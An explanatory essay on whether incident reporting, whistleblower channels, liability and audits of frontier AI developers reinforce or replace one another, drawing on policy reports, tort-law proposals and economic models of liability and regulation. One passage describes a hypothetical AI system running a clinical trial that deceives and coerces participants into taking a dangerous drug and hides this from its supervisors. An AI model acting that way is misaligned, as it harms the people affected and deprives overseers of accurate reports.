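# Do incident reporting, whistleblowing, liability and audits of AI companies work better together than alone?

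## The four levers and what it means for them to complement one another

Incident reporting, whistleblower channels, liability and audits are four levers that people outside an AI company can use to find out whether its systems are as safe as the company says, and to impose some consequence on the company if they are not. Most proposals aim at "frontier" developers, the small group of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable general-purpose models. Many of these developers publish a safety framework, a document that describes how the company will assess and manage severe risks, such as a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company follows its framework, and the four levers are meant to help them find out. Each has a well-known weakness, and much of the interest in combining them comes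 from the hope that one lever will make up for what another lacks.

### Why outsiders need a lever at all

A developer knows which data went into a model, which safety problems came up during development and how the model did on the company's own tests, while regulators, customers and researchers mostly do not. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, treats this information asymmetry as one of the main obstacles to managing AI risk. It adds that the leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. Companies have legitimate reasons for secrecy, including trade secrets and security. They also have a reason to keep bad news about a model quiet, because a developer that delays a release for extra testing can lose market share to a less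 cautious competitor.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by academics after the state's governor asked for advice in 2024, recounts that ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with an accuracy of 63 to 83% while the company told the public that such projections were uncertain or speculative. The evidence about AI companies is less dramatic. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 major developers on how much they disclose, and they averaged 31% for disclosure of their measures against risk and 15% for disclosure of their models' effects after release. A low score means that a developer disclosed little, but its practices could still be good or bad.

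### Who acts, what they learn and what it costs the company

Incident reporting is the duty or practice of telling an authority or the public when an AI system causes harm or nearly does. The company usually makes the report, because it runs the system and keeps the logs, though some schemes also accept reports from users. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares reporting templates from the European Commission, the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) and a research centre at Georgetown University. All three templates include dates, the system involved, the harm and something about the cause. They differ in how much causal analysis they require at the start, and lawmakers disagree about whether an event that harmed nobody counts as an incident. Filing a report is a small burden on the company compared with what can follow if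 an authority investigates, warns the public or fines a company for not reporting.

Incident reporting has a persistent problem with under-reporting. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance even where reporting is compulsory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. One motive is secrecy. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security incidents involving AI agents, describes how worries about exposing intellectual property led to under-reporting under the Biological Weapons Convention. It contrasts this with European aviation, where the law requires reporting, but reports are handled non-punitively and identifying details are removed. Companies also cannot report incidents they have not noticed. In one study of generative AI cloud services, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. Reports improve safety only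 when someone works out what caused the incidents and makes changes.

A whistleblower channel is a protected route by which insiders can report danger or wrongdoing inside or outside the company. The insider is typically an employee, who can reveal things that companies rarely volunteer, such as that a team skipped a test or that a public statement about a safeguard is false. The employee cannot penalise anyone, so that is left to the board, regulator or other recipient of the tip. A channel can have large effects when a strong regulator backs it. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the resulting sanction, recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023.

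The risk of retaliation discourages employees from blowing the whistle. Beri and Baker studied 30 whistleblowing cases from 1978 to 2020, none of them in AI, and found that employers or others retaliated against 17 to 20 of the whistleblowers (57 to 67%). The figure is a range because some records were incomplete. The cases came from public lists of notable whistleblowers, so they can't be used to estimate the rate for whistleblowers in general. People who reported anonymously without harm rarely become famous, and neither do people whose employers silenced them early. Bommasani and colleagues also point to a gap in legal protection. Many existing protections cover reports of lawbreaking, but a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not have broken any law.

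Liability is legal responsibility for causing harm or making misleading statements, which private plaintiffs or the state can enforce in court. It carries its own penalty, because a court can order the company to pay. It also produces information through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side can compel the other to hand over documents and give testimony. To win a negligence case, a plaintiff has to show that the company fell below the standard of care, the level of caution that a court expects, and that this failure caused the harm. Causation is particularly hard to show with AI. Bengio and colleagues note that harms are difficult to trace to specific design choices and that responsibility is spread across the model's developer, the firm that builds an application on it, the business that deploys it and the user. Lawsuits over harm also come late. Bommasani and colleagues recount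 that litigation revealed the tobacco companies' internal knowledge only after devastating consequences for public health.

In an audit, an outside party with access to non-public information examines a company's systems, practices and claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors both verify a company's claims and evaluate its practices against laws, industry norms and other standards. If auditors only verified claims, a company could pass by claiming very little. The paper also defines four levels of audit, based on how much the auditor takes on trust. At the lowest, which it equates with the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. At the highest, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but the methods for that do not exist yet.

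An auditor cannot fine anyone, so a bad finding hurts the company through how others respond, for example when customers leave or insurers raise the premium. The usual complaint about audits is that the audited company pays for them. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for such contracts may slide into "rubber stamping". They already see a related pressure in AI, where outside testers need a developer's goodwill to get access to its next model. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI systems and so have a stake in the growth of auditing, which makes their warnings about it more persuasive.

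### Complements and substitutes

Two levers are complements when adding one raises the benefit of adding the other, and substitutes when adding one lowers that benefit, even if both still help. This definition follows the one that *The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, a review of research on organisational design, takes from the economists Milgrom and Roberts. People often use "complementary" more loosely, to mean only that neither policy replaces the other. Brundage and colleagues use it this way when they write that auditing complements a company's internal safety practices and external regulation.

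The definition fits in one line. Let B(x,y) be the benefit, in reduced risk, of using levers x and y, where each letter takes the value 1 if the lever is in place and 0 if it is not. The levers are complements if

B(1,1) − B(0,1) > B(1,0) − B(0,0).

If x stands for audits and y for a whistleblower channel, the left side is what audits add when a channel already exists, and the right side is what they add when there is none. If the left side is smaller, the levers are substitutes. If the two sides are equal, the combined benefit is the sum of the separate benefits. Rearranging the terms shows that the result is the same whichever lever is added second.

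Suppose, for illustration, that audits alone prevent 4 units of harm and a channel alone prevents 3. If the two together prevent 9, audits add 6 to what the channel prevents, which is more than the 4 they prevent alone, so the levers are complements. If the two together prevent 5, audits add only 2, so the levers are substitutes. A government might still sensibly want both, since together they prevent more harm than either does alone, provided that the extra 2 units are worth the cost of the audits.

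The claim that two levers beat one is therefore weaker than the claim that they are complements. It is true whenever B(1,1) is larger than both B(1,0) and B(0,1). Complements always meet this condition as long as neither lever does harm by itself, but many substitutes meet it too. If companies with audits and a hotline have fewer accidents than companies with audits alone, the hotline probably helps. To conclude that the two are complements, we would also need to know how a hotline affects accidents at companies without audits.

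The levers could plausibly strengthen or weaken one another. Beri and Baker call whistleblower programmes a potential "force multiplier" because tips expose violations of other rules, making those rules more effective. Brundage and colleagues reason that companies are less likely to make misleading statements if their staff can safely report them to an agency, which should make the information auditors use more reliable. They also argue that, while the standard of care for frontier AI is unsettled, an audit can document that a company acted with reasonable care. Such evidence could help a court tell careful firms from careless ones, but it could also protect a careless firm whose auditor missed something.

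Policymakers can also deliberately make one lever a substitute for another. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that a developer could earn an exemption from mandatory incident reporting by testing a model sufficiently before release and publishing a summary of the results. The exemption would reward testing but remove a source of information about whatever the tests had missed.

### Cosmetic safety and decoupling

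Cosmetic safety is visible safety activity that meets requirements or improves a company's reputation without reducing risk much. Critics use narrower terms for parts of it, such as "transparency washing" for disclosure that leads to no real change. Organisational researchers use "decoupling" for a gap between a firm's formal policies and what it does, or between what it does and the intended result.

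Suppose a company's policy says that a safety committee must approve every new model. If managers release models before the committee has met, the company's practice doesn't follow its policy. Now suppose the committee does meet and runs every test in its manual, but the tests are all in English and the people who misuse the model write in other languages. The practice then follows the policy but doesn't reduce the risk of misuse.

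In that condition, the company could satisfy all four levers. It reports every incident its monitors catch, but the monitors look for the same English phrases as the tests. The hotline works, but employees see every rule obeyed and have nothing to report. An auditor confirms that the committee met and followed the manual. If somebody sues, the company's lawyers produce the minutes and the audit as proof of care. This is a common dependence, in which several levers fail together because they rely on the same source, here the company's own idea of what to test for.

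### Three views of the combination

Those who see the levers as a package can cite Bommasani and colleagues, who call their own principles a package and describe the approach as "trust but verify". In their view, policymakers should draw on what developers know about their own technology while making sure that others can check it, with the help of third-party evaluation, whistleblower protection and reports of harm after release. But they describe the principles as "not mutually exclusive", which is a much weaker claim than saying that each one raises the value of the rest. Liability is not one of the principles, and lawsuits appear in the report mostly as something a careful company can avoid through disclosure and independent checks.

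Bengio and colleagues make a more general argument for layering, called defence in depth. Vaccines, masks and hand-washing are each imperfect, but together they cut infections substantially, and layers of AI safeguards might reduce risk in the same way. The argument assumes that the layers are independent, which they are not if they all depend on the same thing. It also supports only the claim that several layers work better than one, not that they complement one another, since layers that catch each other's misses may well be substitutes.

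Others would rely mainly on one lever and use the rest, if at all, to support it. A more pessimistic view is that badly combined levers weaken each other. For example, staff who fear a lawsuit may stop writing incidents down, or a lenient audit may earn a company a safe harbour, a rule that shields a party from a penalty or lawsuit if it meets a stated condition. In the worst case, B(1,1) falls below B(1,0), so adding the second lever leaves the public less safe.

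### What evidence there is

Policy arguments and formal models can show how the levers might interact. Statutes and court records show where the law connects them in practice. Statistical studies and case histories come mostly from older industries, such as finance and pharmaceuticals, and apply to AI only by analogy. The evidence also includes a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

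Direct evidence on AI companies is recent and thin. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that evidence on how well AI risk management works in practice was still limited, that no standardised external audits of safety frameworks existed, and that it was too early to judge the new transparency laws in detail. Brundage and colleagues estimated that the specialised workforce for outside testing was probably only a few hundred full-time employees.

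Incident data are scarce partly because few governments ask for them. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists only the EU, California and, from 2027, New York as having mandatory reporting rules specific to AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers places including Australia, the United Kingdom and Israel, and counts recommendations as well as duties. Of its 105 entries on serious incident reporting, 78 record that no rule exists.

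In research on other kinds of organisation, a result about one of the six possible pairs of levers, such as audits and fines, doesn't show what happens when a company faces all four. *The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts* urges researchers to look for complementary effects among many elements at once, because studying a few selected elements gives a poor picture of the whole system.

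## The case for relying mainly on one lever

A government that relied on one lever would not have to work out how four interact. Different writers have argued for putting liability, audits, disclosure or whistleblowing first, although almost none would drop the others. Each proposal also needs at least one other lever to work, and its supporters often say little about that dependence.

### Liability first

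The most developed proposal comes from Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil starts from a negative externality. An AI developer collects the profits from a powerful model, while strangers bear much of the risk, such as the risk that terrorists use it to build a bioweapon. The textbook remedy is to make whoever creates a risk pay for it. Governments can do this with a carbon tax because economists can estimate the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide. Nobody can price an AI company's decisions that way, but any harm that does occur should be easier to trace to a particular system. Weil therefore proposes that courts make developers pay after the harm occurs.

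In negligence cases, courts ask fairly narrow questions about whether someone took reasonable care. Weil notes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that when an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the driver needed such a heavy car. Weil expects courts to treat AI developers similarly, asking whether they ran the standard tests but not whether anyone should have built the system at all. The alternative is strict liability, which makes people pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. It already applies to people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers.

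Under strict liability, the state doesn't have to know which precautions work. Suppose a new model has a 2% chance of causing $1 billion of harm, so its developer would pay $20 million on average. An extra round of testing that cuts the chance to 1% would save $10 million on average, so the developer will pay for the testing if it costs $5 million but not if it costs $15 million. The developer can make the same comparison for every precaution it knows of, and it gains by inventing new ones. A court gets involved only if harm occurs, and then it has to decide whether the system caused the harm and how large the harm was, but not what a careful developer would have done.

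In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), Weil adds that strict liability works even when experts disagree about the danger. A legislature needs some agreement on how risky AI is before it can write sensible rules. Under strict liability, AI companies will pay large damages if the pessimists are right and small damages if they are wrong.

The largest harms are a problem for liability, because a company cannot pay more than it has, and a bad enough catastrophe might leave no working courts. Weil proposes that courts charge for those risks in smaller cases, by awarding punitive damages on top of compensation. In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives and coerces people into taking a dangerous drug, and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary compensation comes to $10 million. But the case also reveals that the company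 deployed a system that could have done far worse. If the jury finds that the deployment carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm is $2 billion, and each participant receives another $20 million in punitive damages.

American courts usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and they are reluctant to award a high multiple of the compensation. Weil concedes this and would prefer legislation to waiting for judges. The jury would also have to put a number on a catastrophe that never happened. Weil replies that a regulator deciding how strict to be has to make the same estimate earlier, before any system has failed. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Cristian Trout, a researcher on AI insurance, doubts that punitive damages would make developers more careful, because the signal is indirect and noisy. Trout suggests that the government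 instead insure the largest risks itself and charge developers premiums that reflect them.

### How liability would bring in audits

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. A developer that could neither find an affordable policy nor raise enough capital to insure itself could not deploy. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) argues that this would produce better audits. Weil shares the worry that auditors who depend on developers for business will be lenient, as credit-rating agencies were before the 2008 financial crisis. An insurer loses its own money if it mistakes a dangerous company for a safe one, so it would hire specialists or independent evaluators, keep monitoring the company during the policy, and make cover conditional on fixing problems. The government would set the minimum cover and check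 that insurers could pay claims.

Insurers have funded safety testing in other industries. Fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment in 1894, and American car insurers fund an institute that rates cars for safety.

The liability-first proposal includes audits, because an insurer that must cover a company's liability has a reason to order them. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on an early version of the California report, Weil and Arnold (2025) warn that insurance probably won't work without liability. In effect, they are arguing that liability and audits are complements, since audits are more useful when somebody would have to pay for an audit's mistakes.

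But insurance can also make companies less careful, because someone else pays for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examines when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh this problem. Insurers try hardest when a few large policies expose them to rare disasters, and when they specialise in one industry. Mutuals, which are insurers owned by their policyholders, have an especially good record. American Nuclear Insurers, a specialist though not a mutual, has nuclear engineers on its permanent staff, inspects power plants and bases premiums partly on what the inspectors find. The studies of pollution insurance that Trout reviews also support the point about rare disasters. Insurance seems to reduce catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills, but sometimes seems to make small and frequent pollution worse.

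Insurers do much less to prevent harm when they compete for many small policies. They may underprice a new risk to win customers, then learn what it costs from later claims. An insurer that makes a client safer may also lose that client to a cheaper rival. If the law requires only reasonable care, the insurer can save money by helping clients win lawsuits instead of prevent harm.

Trout concludes that AI insurance could reduce catastrophic risk, but only with a carefully designed mandate. Existing policies almost certainly exclude losses from war, radiation and the failure of critical infrastructure. The largest companies could meet a loose mandate through a "captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent and has little reason to challenge it. Trout would ban captives and require only the few frontier developers to buy cover, with limits of $2 billion or more for named catastrophes.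 Insurers probably would not sell policies much above $500 million, so besides setting a minimum and checking solvency, the government would have to press the developers to form a mutual insurer or make insurers pool the risk. Trout works for an AI insurance company and so has an interest in the idea, although the company did not fund the research.

Weil and Trout also disagree about capping liability. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout proposes a version of the American system for nuclear power, in which the developer alone would be strictly liable for certain catastrophes, up to a limit. A cap keeps the risk insurable, and it weakens deterrence only slightly if it is well above what the developer could pay anyway. Weil thinks a cap makes sense if the aim is to compensate victims, but argues that developers should bear the risk of extreme harm because no regulator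 knows how to make advanced AI safe.

*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) is more sceptical of insurers because of their record in cybersecurity. Companies did not have to report most cyberattacks, so insurers had little data. A wave of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised them, and they doubled or tripled many premiums. Clients disliked intrusive inspections, so insurers mostly relied on questionnaires and set premiums by revenue or industry. A company that improved its security often saved nothing on its premium. Trout answers that insurers can still refuse cover to companies without specific protections, and that even crude pricing discourages risky activity. But neither answer supplies the missing data, and if AI incidents stay as hidden as cyberattacks did, AI insurers will have the same trouble. The liability-first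 case therefore depends on incident reporting as well as audits.

### Harms that lawsuits do not reach

*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School, shows how strict liability can fail when damages exceed a company's assets. In its example, a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets can release a model in a way that carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so strict liability gives it no reason to choose the safer release. A negligence rule gives it some reason to do so, because extra care might persuade a jury that it was not at fault. Ramakrishnan adds that a developer already facing ruinous damages might gamble on an even riskier product to stay in business.

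Weil's punitive damages are meant to solve this problem, but they depend on how often near misses occur. Suppose there are n near misses for every catastrophe of size H. To charge developers for the whole risk, courts must award H/n in each near miss. If a developer and its insurer can pay at most L, then H/n cannot exceed L, and the scheme fully covers only catastrophes up to

H = n × L.

Weil contrasts a world with 1,000 near misses per catastrophe and a world with ten. Trout estimates that commercial insurers will cover at most about $20 billion for one company. If L is that amount, the scheme could cover a $20 trillion catastrophe in the first world but only a $200 billion one in the second. For comparison, COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Nobody knows which world is closer to ours, and both figures rest on the generous assumption that every near miss ends in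 a successful lawsuit.

Companies might also learn to avoid near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil accepts this possibility in a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and would make punitive damages depend heavily on how closely the smaller harm is tied to the larger risk. But a jury could hardly judge that connection without technical evaluations of the model.

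Even strict liability requires proof that the defendant's system caused the harm. In Weil's example, Meta releases a model openly, other companies learn from it and start to catch up, OpenAI rushes in response, and its next system hurts someone. No court would hold Meta liable. Liability can also be unclear when companies are in different countries. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, imagines a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local company may be liable, but the law has not settled whether the American one is. And if AI systems spread political disinformation, there may be nobody with the right to sue. Weil argues that liability should be the main instrument, with others filling such gaps.

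### Audits or licensing first

The main argument for inspection is that it can happen before anyone is hurt. Compensation after a pandemic does not bring anyone back, so a check on irreversible harm is useful only if it comes before the harm. Ramakrishnan defends negligence law but concludes that it cannot be the main protection against the most dangerous models. Ramakrishnan argues that developers should also have a legal duty to investigate and reduce risks, and that officials or independent experts should have the power to check that they do so in advance. Ramakrishnan also expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage developers from looking for dangers in their own models, but inspectors would look for them anyway.

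Kaminski adds in *The Developing Law of AI* that AI often creates a risk of future harm, or harms spread across a whole system, which lawsuits handle poorly. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed private verifiers, objects that courts settle the standard of care only after an injury, and that the judges and juries who decide it are not experts. The strictest form of prior inspection is licensing, as with prescription drugs, which American companies cannot sell until the regulator approves them. Even Weil would consider licensing as a backstop if near misses turned out to be rare.

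The plan needs inspectors, who are scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that there are a few hundred full-time testers in the whole field. Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of the leading developers founded many of the independent testing groups, and that many of these experts probably still hold shares in the companies they would inspect. These ties add to the pressure the groups already face because they need the companies' goodwill. Licensing the verifiers, as Fathom wants, would let the government remove lenient ones. Weil replies that a government able to recognise lenient verdicts on frontier AI would have little need to outsource the work. This is a good objection, but it applies in part to Weil's own plan. Insurers would have to recruit from the same small pool of experts, so Weil's plan would change whom the experts answer to without increasing their number.

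Inspection before release also misses some dangers. Tran argues that certain harms appear only once people use a system in the real world. A licensing authority would therefore need incident reports to tell when to reopen an approval. It would also need some form of liability to penalize developers that deceive the inspectors or deploy without permission. Ramakrishnan suggests connecting liability to inspection by making a developer that wrongfully harms someone pay extra damages if it had not hired competent independent experts to look for that kind of risk.

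### Disclosure first

Others think it is too early to settle on precautions. In an earlier article that Ramakrishnan quotes, Dean Ball and Ramakrishnan call reducing uncertainty about the risks one of the main tasks of frontier AI regulation, and arguably the main one for now. They suggest that, at a minimum, developers might have to disclose important facts about their riskiest activities, such as training and safety testing. A government that writes detailed rules before it has this information may require the wrong things.

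Schwarcz and Wolff reach a similar view by looking at cybersecurity. They argue that if the United States had required companies to report cyberattacks twenty years earlier, people would now know much more about which safeguards work. They therefore approve of California's decision to emphasise reporting and transparency over liability in its 2025 frontier AI law.

Reports still need somebody to act on them, and Schwarcz and Wolff expect governments and insurers to use the data. Their argument is therefore that reporting makes the other levers work better. They also say that companies kept cyberattacks quiet for fear of lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity. A legal duty to report does not remove those fears. Unless someone can detect and punish a failure to report, the companies with the most to hide have the most reason to stay silent. Ramakrishnan also raises the possibility of extra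 damages for developers that fail to discover and disclose the harm they cause.

The choice between disclosure and licensing depends on how severe early failures will be. Using disclosure to learn first is sensible if those failures are small enough to learn from. Weil's proposal for punitive damages depends on the same assumption. The case for inspecting models before release is much stronger if the first serious failure could be a catastrophe.

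### Whistleblowing first

Employees can raise the alarm without the company's consent, before a model is released and before any incident occurs. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, argue that AI changes so quickly, and outsiders understand it so poorly, that employees are much better placed than regulators to spot risks. Both work on supporting AI whistleblowers, and Koch runs an organisation that does so. But they also write that it is "equally important" to have an agency with the power to act on what employees tell it, and they do not claim that protecting employees would be enough.

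Suppose an engineer tells a state attorney general that a company rigged a safety test. The attorney general needs someone who can examine the test, and perhaps run it again, which is an auditor's work. The attorney general can then punish the company only if it has broken a law. Ganz and Koch think people stay silent mainly because they expect nothing to happen, so they want agencies to have ready access to technical experts and to meet deadlines for responding.

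Employees who speak up can also lose a lot of money. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures showing that engineers at Anthropic earn a median of about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57% of it in equity. Existing whistleblower laws do not explicitly protect that equity. Foreign employees may also lose their visas if the company fires them. And employees can only report what they can see. If Ramakrishnan is right that liability discourages companies from investigating, employees will have fewer worrying test results to report.

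### The cost of using several levers

Each extra lever costs money, even if it helps. After one serious incident, a developer might have to report to a regulator, notify its insurer, answer an auditor and preserve documents for a lawsuit, giving much of the same information each time. These costs do not shrink in proportion to a company's size. If the work costs $500,000 a year, that is 5% of revenue for a company that brings in $10 million and 0.005% for one that brings in $10 billion.

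According to Weil, Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas worries that differing state liability rules would stifle innovation and disadvantage smaller developers. Weil replies that strict liability contains no procedures that could differ from state to state, because the company simply pays for the harm it causes. That is true of strict liability alone, but compulsory insurance would add the cost of premiums. Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that they would charge about 6 to 10% of the policy limit each year for catastrophe cover of up to a few hundred million dollars. A $200 million policy would then cost $12 million to $20 million a year, which a leading developer could easily afford but a start-up probably could not. Trout's mandate would apply only to the few companies at the frontier, and Trout suggests that if it were extended to smaller developers, the required cover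 could depend on the scale of their activity.

Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability would greatly increase duplicated insurance cover and raise its total cost. Victims can end up paying too, and the rule could leave them worse off if that cost exceeded the benefit of greater safety.

Weil also argues that safety rules and liability are substitutes. If a rule is clearly worth its cost, a company that expects to pay for harm will probably follow it anyway, so making it mandatory adds little but paperwork. This is convincing for harms that the company could pay for and that victims could prove in court. Where the damage would exceed the company's assets, or nobody could sue, liability gives the company much less reason to be careful, and inspection adds more.

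The cost argument therefore supports lighter duties for small firms more strongly than it supports dropping a lever altogether. Governments could also cut paperwork by letting companies file one incident report for the regulator, the insurer and the auditor. But all three would then rely on a single account written by the company.

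## What formal models say about combining levers

Since the 1980s, economists have studied whether a government should make firms pay for the harm they cause, set safety rules in advance, or do both. In their models, "safety regulation" means a minimum level of care that a firm must meet before it may operate. An audit that a company must pass before releasing a model is much like such a rule, so these results are the closest thing to a theory of how liability and audits interact. Whistleblowers and incident reports hardly appear in the models, but simple probability shows how they could interact with the other levers.

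### Why a government might want both rules and liability

The usual starting point is *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983, published in 1984), which compares liability with regulation on four points. Liability leaves each firm to decide how careful to be, which works well if firms understand their own risks better than a regulator does. It works badly if firms cannot pay for the harm they cause, or if victims are unlikely to sue, perhaps because the harm is hard to trace or takes years to appear. Liability also has lower administrative costs, because courts act only after an accident, while a regulator also has to check firms that would never have hurt anyone. Shavell (2012) argued that this saving should let courts examine a firm's behaviour in more detail than regulators do.

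For frontier AI, the developers' greater knowledge favours liability, while the size of the worst accidents and the difficulty of tracing harm favour regulation.

In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell shows mathematically why a government might want both liability and regulation. In the model, each firm knows how much harm it could cause, but the regulator knows only how that harm varies across firms. The regulator therefore sets one standard for all firms, which is too strict for the safest and too lax for the most dangerous. Liability makes dangerous firms more careful than safe ones, but not careful enough, because victims may not sue and firms may not be able to pay.

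In Shavell's numerical example, an accident would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, depending on the firm. Under regulation alone, the best standard requires every firm to spend $86.12 on care. If firms are also liable, each owns $80,000, and victims sue 90% of the time, the best standard falls to $70, because most firms spend more than that anyway for fear of a lawsuit. Only firms that would cause less than about $13,000 of harm spend just the required $70. If firms own $70,000 and victims sue 65% of the time, the best standard is $76. If firms own $60,000 and victims sue only half the time, liability is too weak to make any firm exceed the $86.12 standard, so adding it to regulation achieves nothing.

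Shavell also considers a danger that the regulator understands better than the firms do. In the example with $80,000 firms, the best standard is $70 if the firms have judged this danger correctly and $81 if they have underestimated it. If they have overestimated it, fear of lawsuits already makes them careful enough, and there should be no standard at all. Incident reporting could give a regulator this better understanding, because a regulator that receives reports from every developer may notice a pattern that no single developer can see. It could then tighten the standard. It could also tell the developers about the pattern, in which case liability would do more to make them careful.

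### When firms cannot predict what a court will require

Shavell's model assumes strict liability. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, instead study negligence, and examine what happens when firms are unsure where the standard of care lies. In a working-paper version, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) write a firm's expected cost as

C(x) + A(x) × R(x),

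where C(x) is the cost of taking care x, A(x) is the expected loss from accidents, and R(x) is the chance that a court would find x too low. Extra care helps the firm in two ways, by preventing accidents and by making it more likely to win in court.

Suppose that a firm is taking the right amount of care, that its expected accident losses are $10 million, and that a court would find it negligent half the time. The firm could save $1 million by skipping some tests, which would add $1 million to the expected losses. If the standard of care is vague, skipping the tests might raise the chance of losing in court only from 50% to 52%. The firm's expected damages would then rise by $720,000, from $5 million to $5.72 million. That is less than the $1 million it saves, so it skips the tests. If the standard is fairly clear, skipping the tests might raise the chance of losing to 80% and the expected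 damages to $8.8 million. The firm then keeps the tests, and it may add others that cost more than the losses they prevent, because a little extra care makes it much more likely to win.

Firms therefore take too little care when uncertainty is great and too much when it is slight. A minimum safety standard makes them more careful in both cases, so it helps in the first and does harm in the second. Kolstad and colleagues gave genetic engineering as an example of a technology with great uncertainty. Frontier AI is a good example now because its standard of care is unsettled.

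In this model, regulation also makes liability more effective. Kolstad and colleagues assume that no court would accept less care than the regulator requires. Once firms can rule out the most lenient verdicts, they consider the strict ones more likely and take more care than the regulator requires. The best regulatory standard is therefore usually below the ideal level of care, because liability makes up the difference. How much it makes up depends on how firms revise their expectations, which is an assumption of the model.

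In a comment on the article, Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) also pointed out a gap in the proof, since the damages in the cases a firm loses may differ from the average over all accidents. The argument holds if courts award the damages expected before the accident, and if the chance of an accident is unrelated to how the court later sees the case.

### When firms differ in wealth

Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, objects that Shavell's case for combining liability and regulation depends on courts repeatedly failing to adjust damages for victims who don't sue. If victims sue only half the time, a court can double the damages so that the firm expects to pay the right amount. Schmitz proves that if courts do this and all firms are equally wealthy, combining liability and regulation is never better than using the better one alone.

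To see why, suppose every firm owns $1 million. Liability gives firms the right incentive for any accident that costs up to $1 million. For larger accidents, they take only as much care as they would for a $1 million one. A standard below that level of care does not affect the most dangerous firms, which already exceed it, and forces the safest firms to waste money. If the standard is higher, no firm does more than it requires, so liability has no effect.

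This changes if some firms are rich and others poor. Suppose care can take any value x from 0 to 1 and costs x²/2. An accident happens with probability 1 − x, victims always sue, and the harm h from an accident is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Half the firms have wealth of 1 and can pay for any accident, while the other half have only 0.2. Each firm's expected cost to society is the cost of its care plus the expected harm:

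x²/2 + (1 − x)h.

The cost to society is lowest when x = h, so a firm that could do twice as much harm should take twice as much care. If a firm chooses some other level, the extra cost is (x − h)²/2. When every firm chooses the ideal level, the average cost is 0.333. Without any rules, no firm takes care and the average is 0.5.

The best standard under regulation alone is 0.5, which is ideal for a firm of average harmfulness. Every firm meets it exactly, and the average cost is 0.375.

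Under liability alone, rich firms pay for all the harm they cause, so they choose the ideal level of care and cost society 0.333 on average. Poor firms never pay more than 0.2, so their level of care never exceeds 0.2, and they cost society 0.419 on average. The average over both groups is 0.376, almost the same as under regulation.

With both liability and the 0.5 standard, poor firms do exactly what the standard requires, so their cost stays at 0.375. Rich firms that could cause more than 0.5 of harm take extra care because they would have to pay for that harm, which lowers the rich group's cost to 0.354. The overall average is 0.365.

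The government can do better still by lowering the standard. A standard of s makes the less harmful firms take too much care, whether they are rich or poor, and leaves the more harmful poor firms taking too little. Averaged over all firms, these errors raise the cost above the ideal by

[2s³ + (1 − s)³] / 12.

This is smallest when s is about 0.414, which gives an average cost of 0.362.

| Rule | Rich firms | Poor firms | Average |
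|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Standard of 0.5 alone | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Liability alone | 0.333 | 0.419 | 0.376 |
| Liability and a standard of 0.5 | 0.354 | 0.375 | 0.365 |
| Liability and a standard of 0.414 | 0.345 | 0.379 | 0.362 |
| Ideal care | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

Using both liability and a standard removes almost a third of the avoidable cost that remains under the best standard alone. The two are still substitutes in this model, because liability reduces the cost by 0.124 without a standard but by only 0.013 with one. Economists in this field often call such a pair "complementary" in the looser sense that a government should use both.

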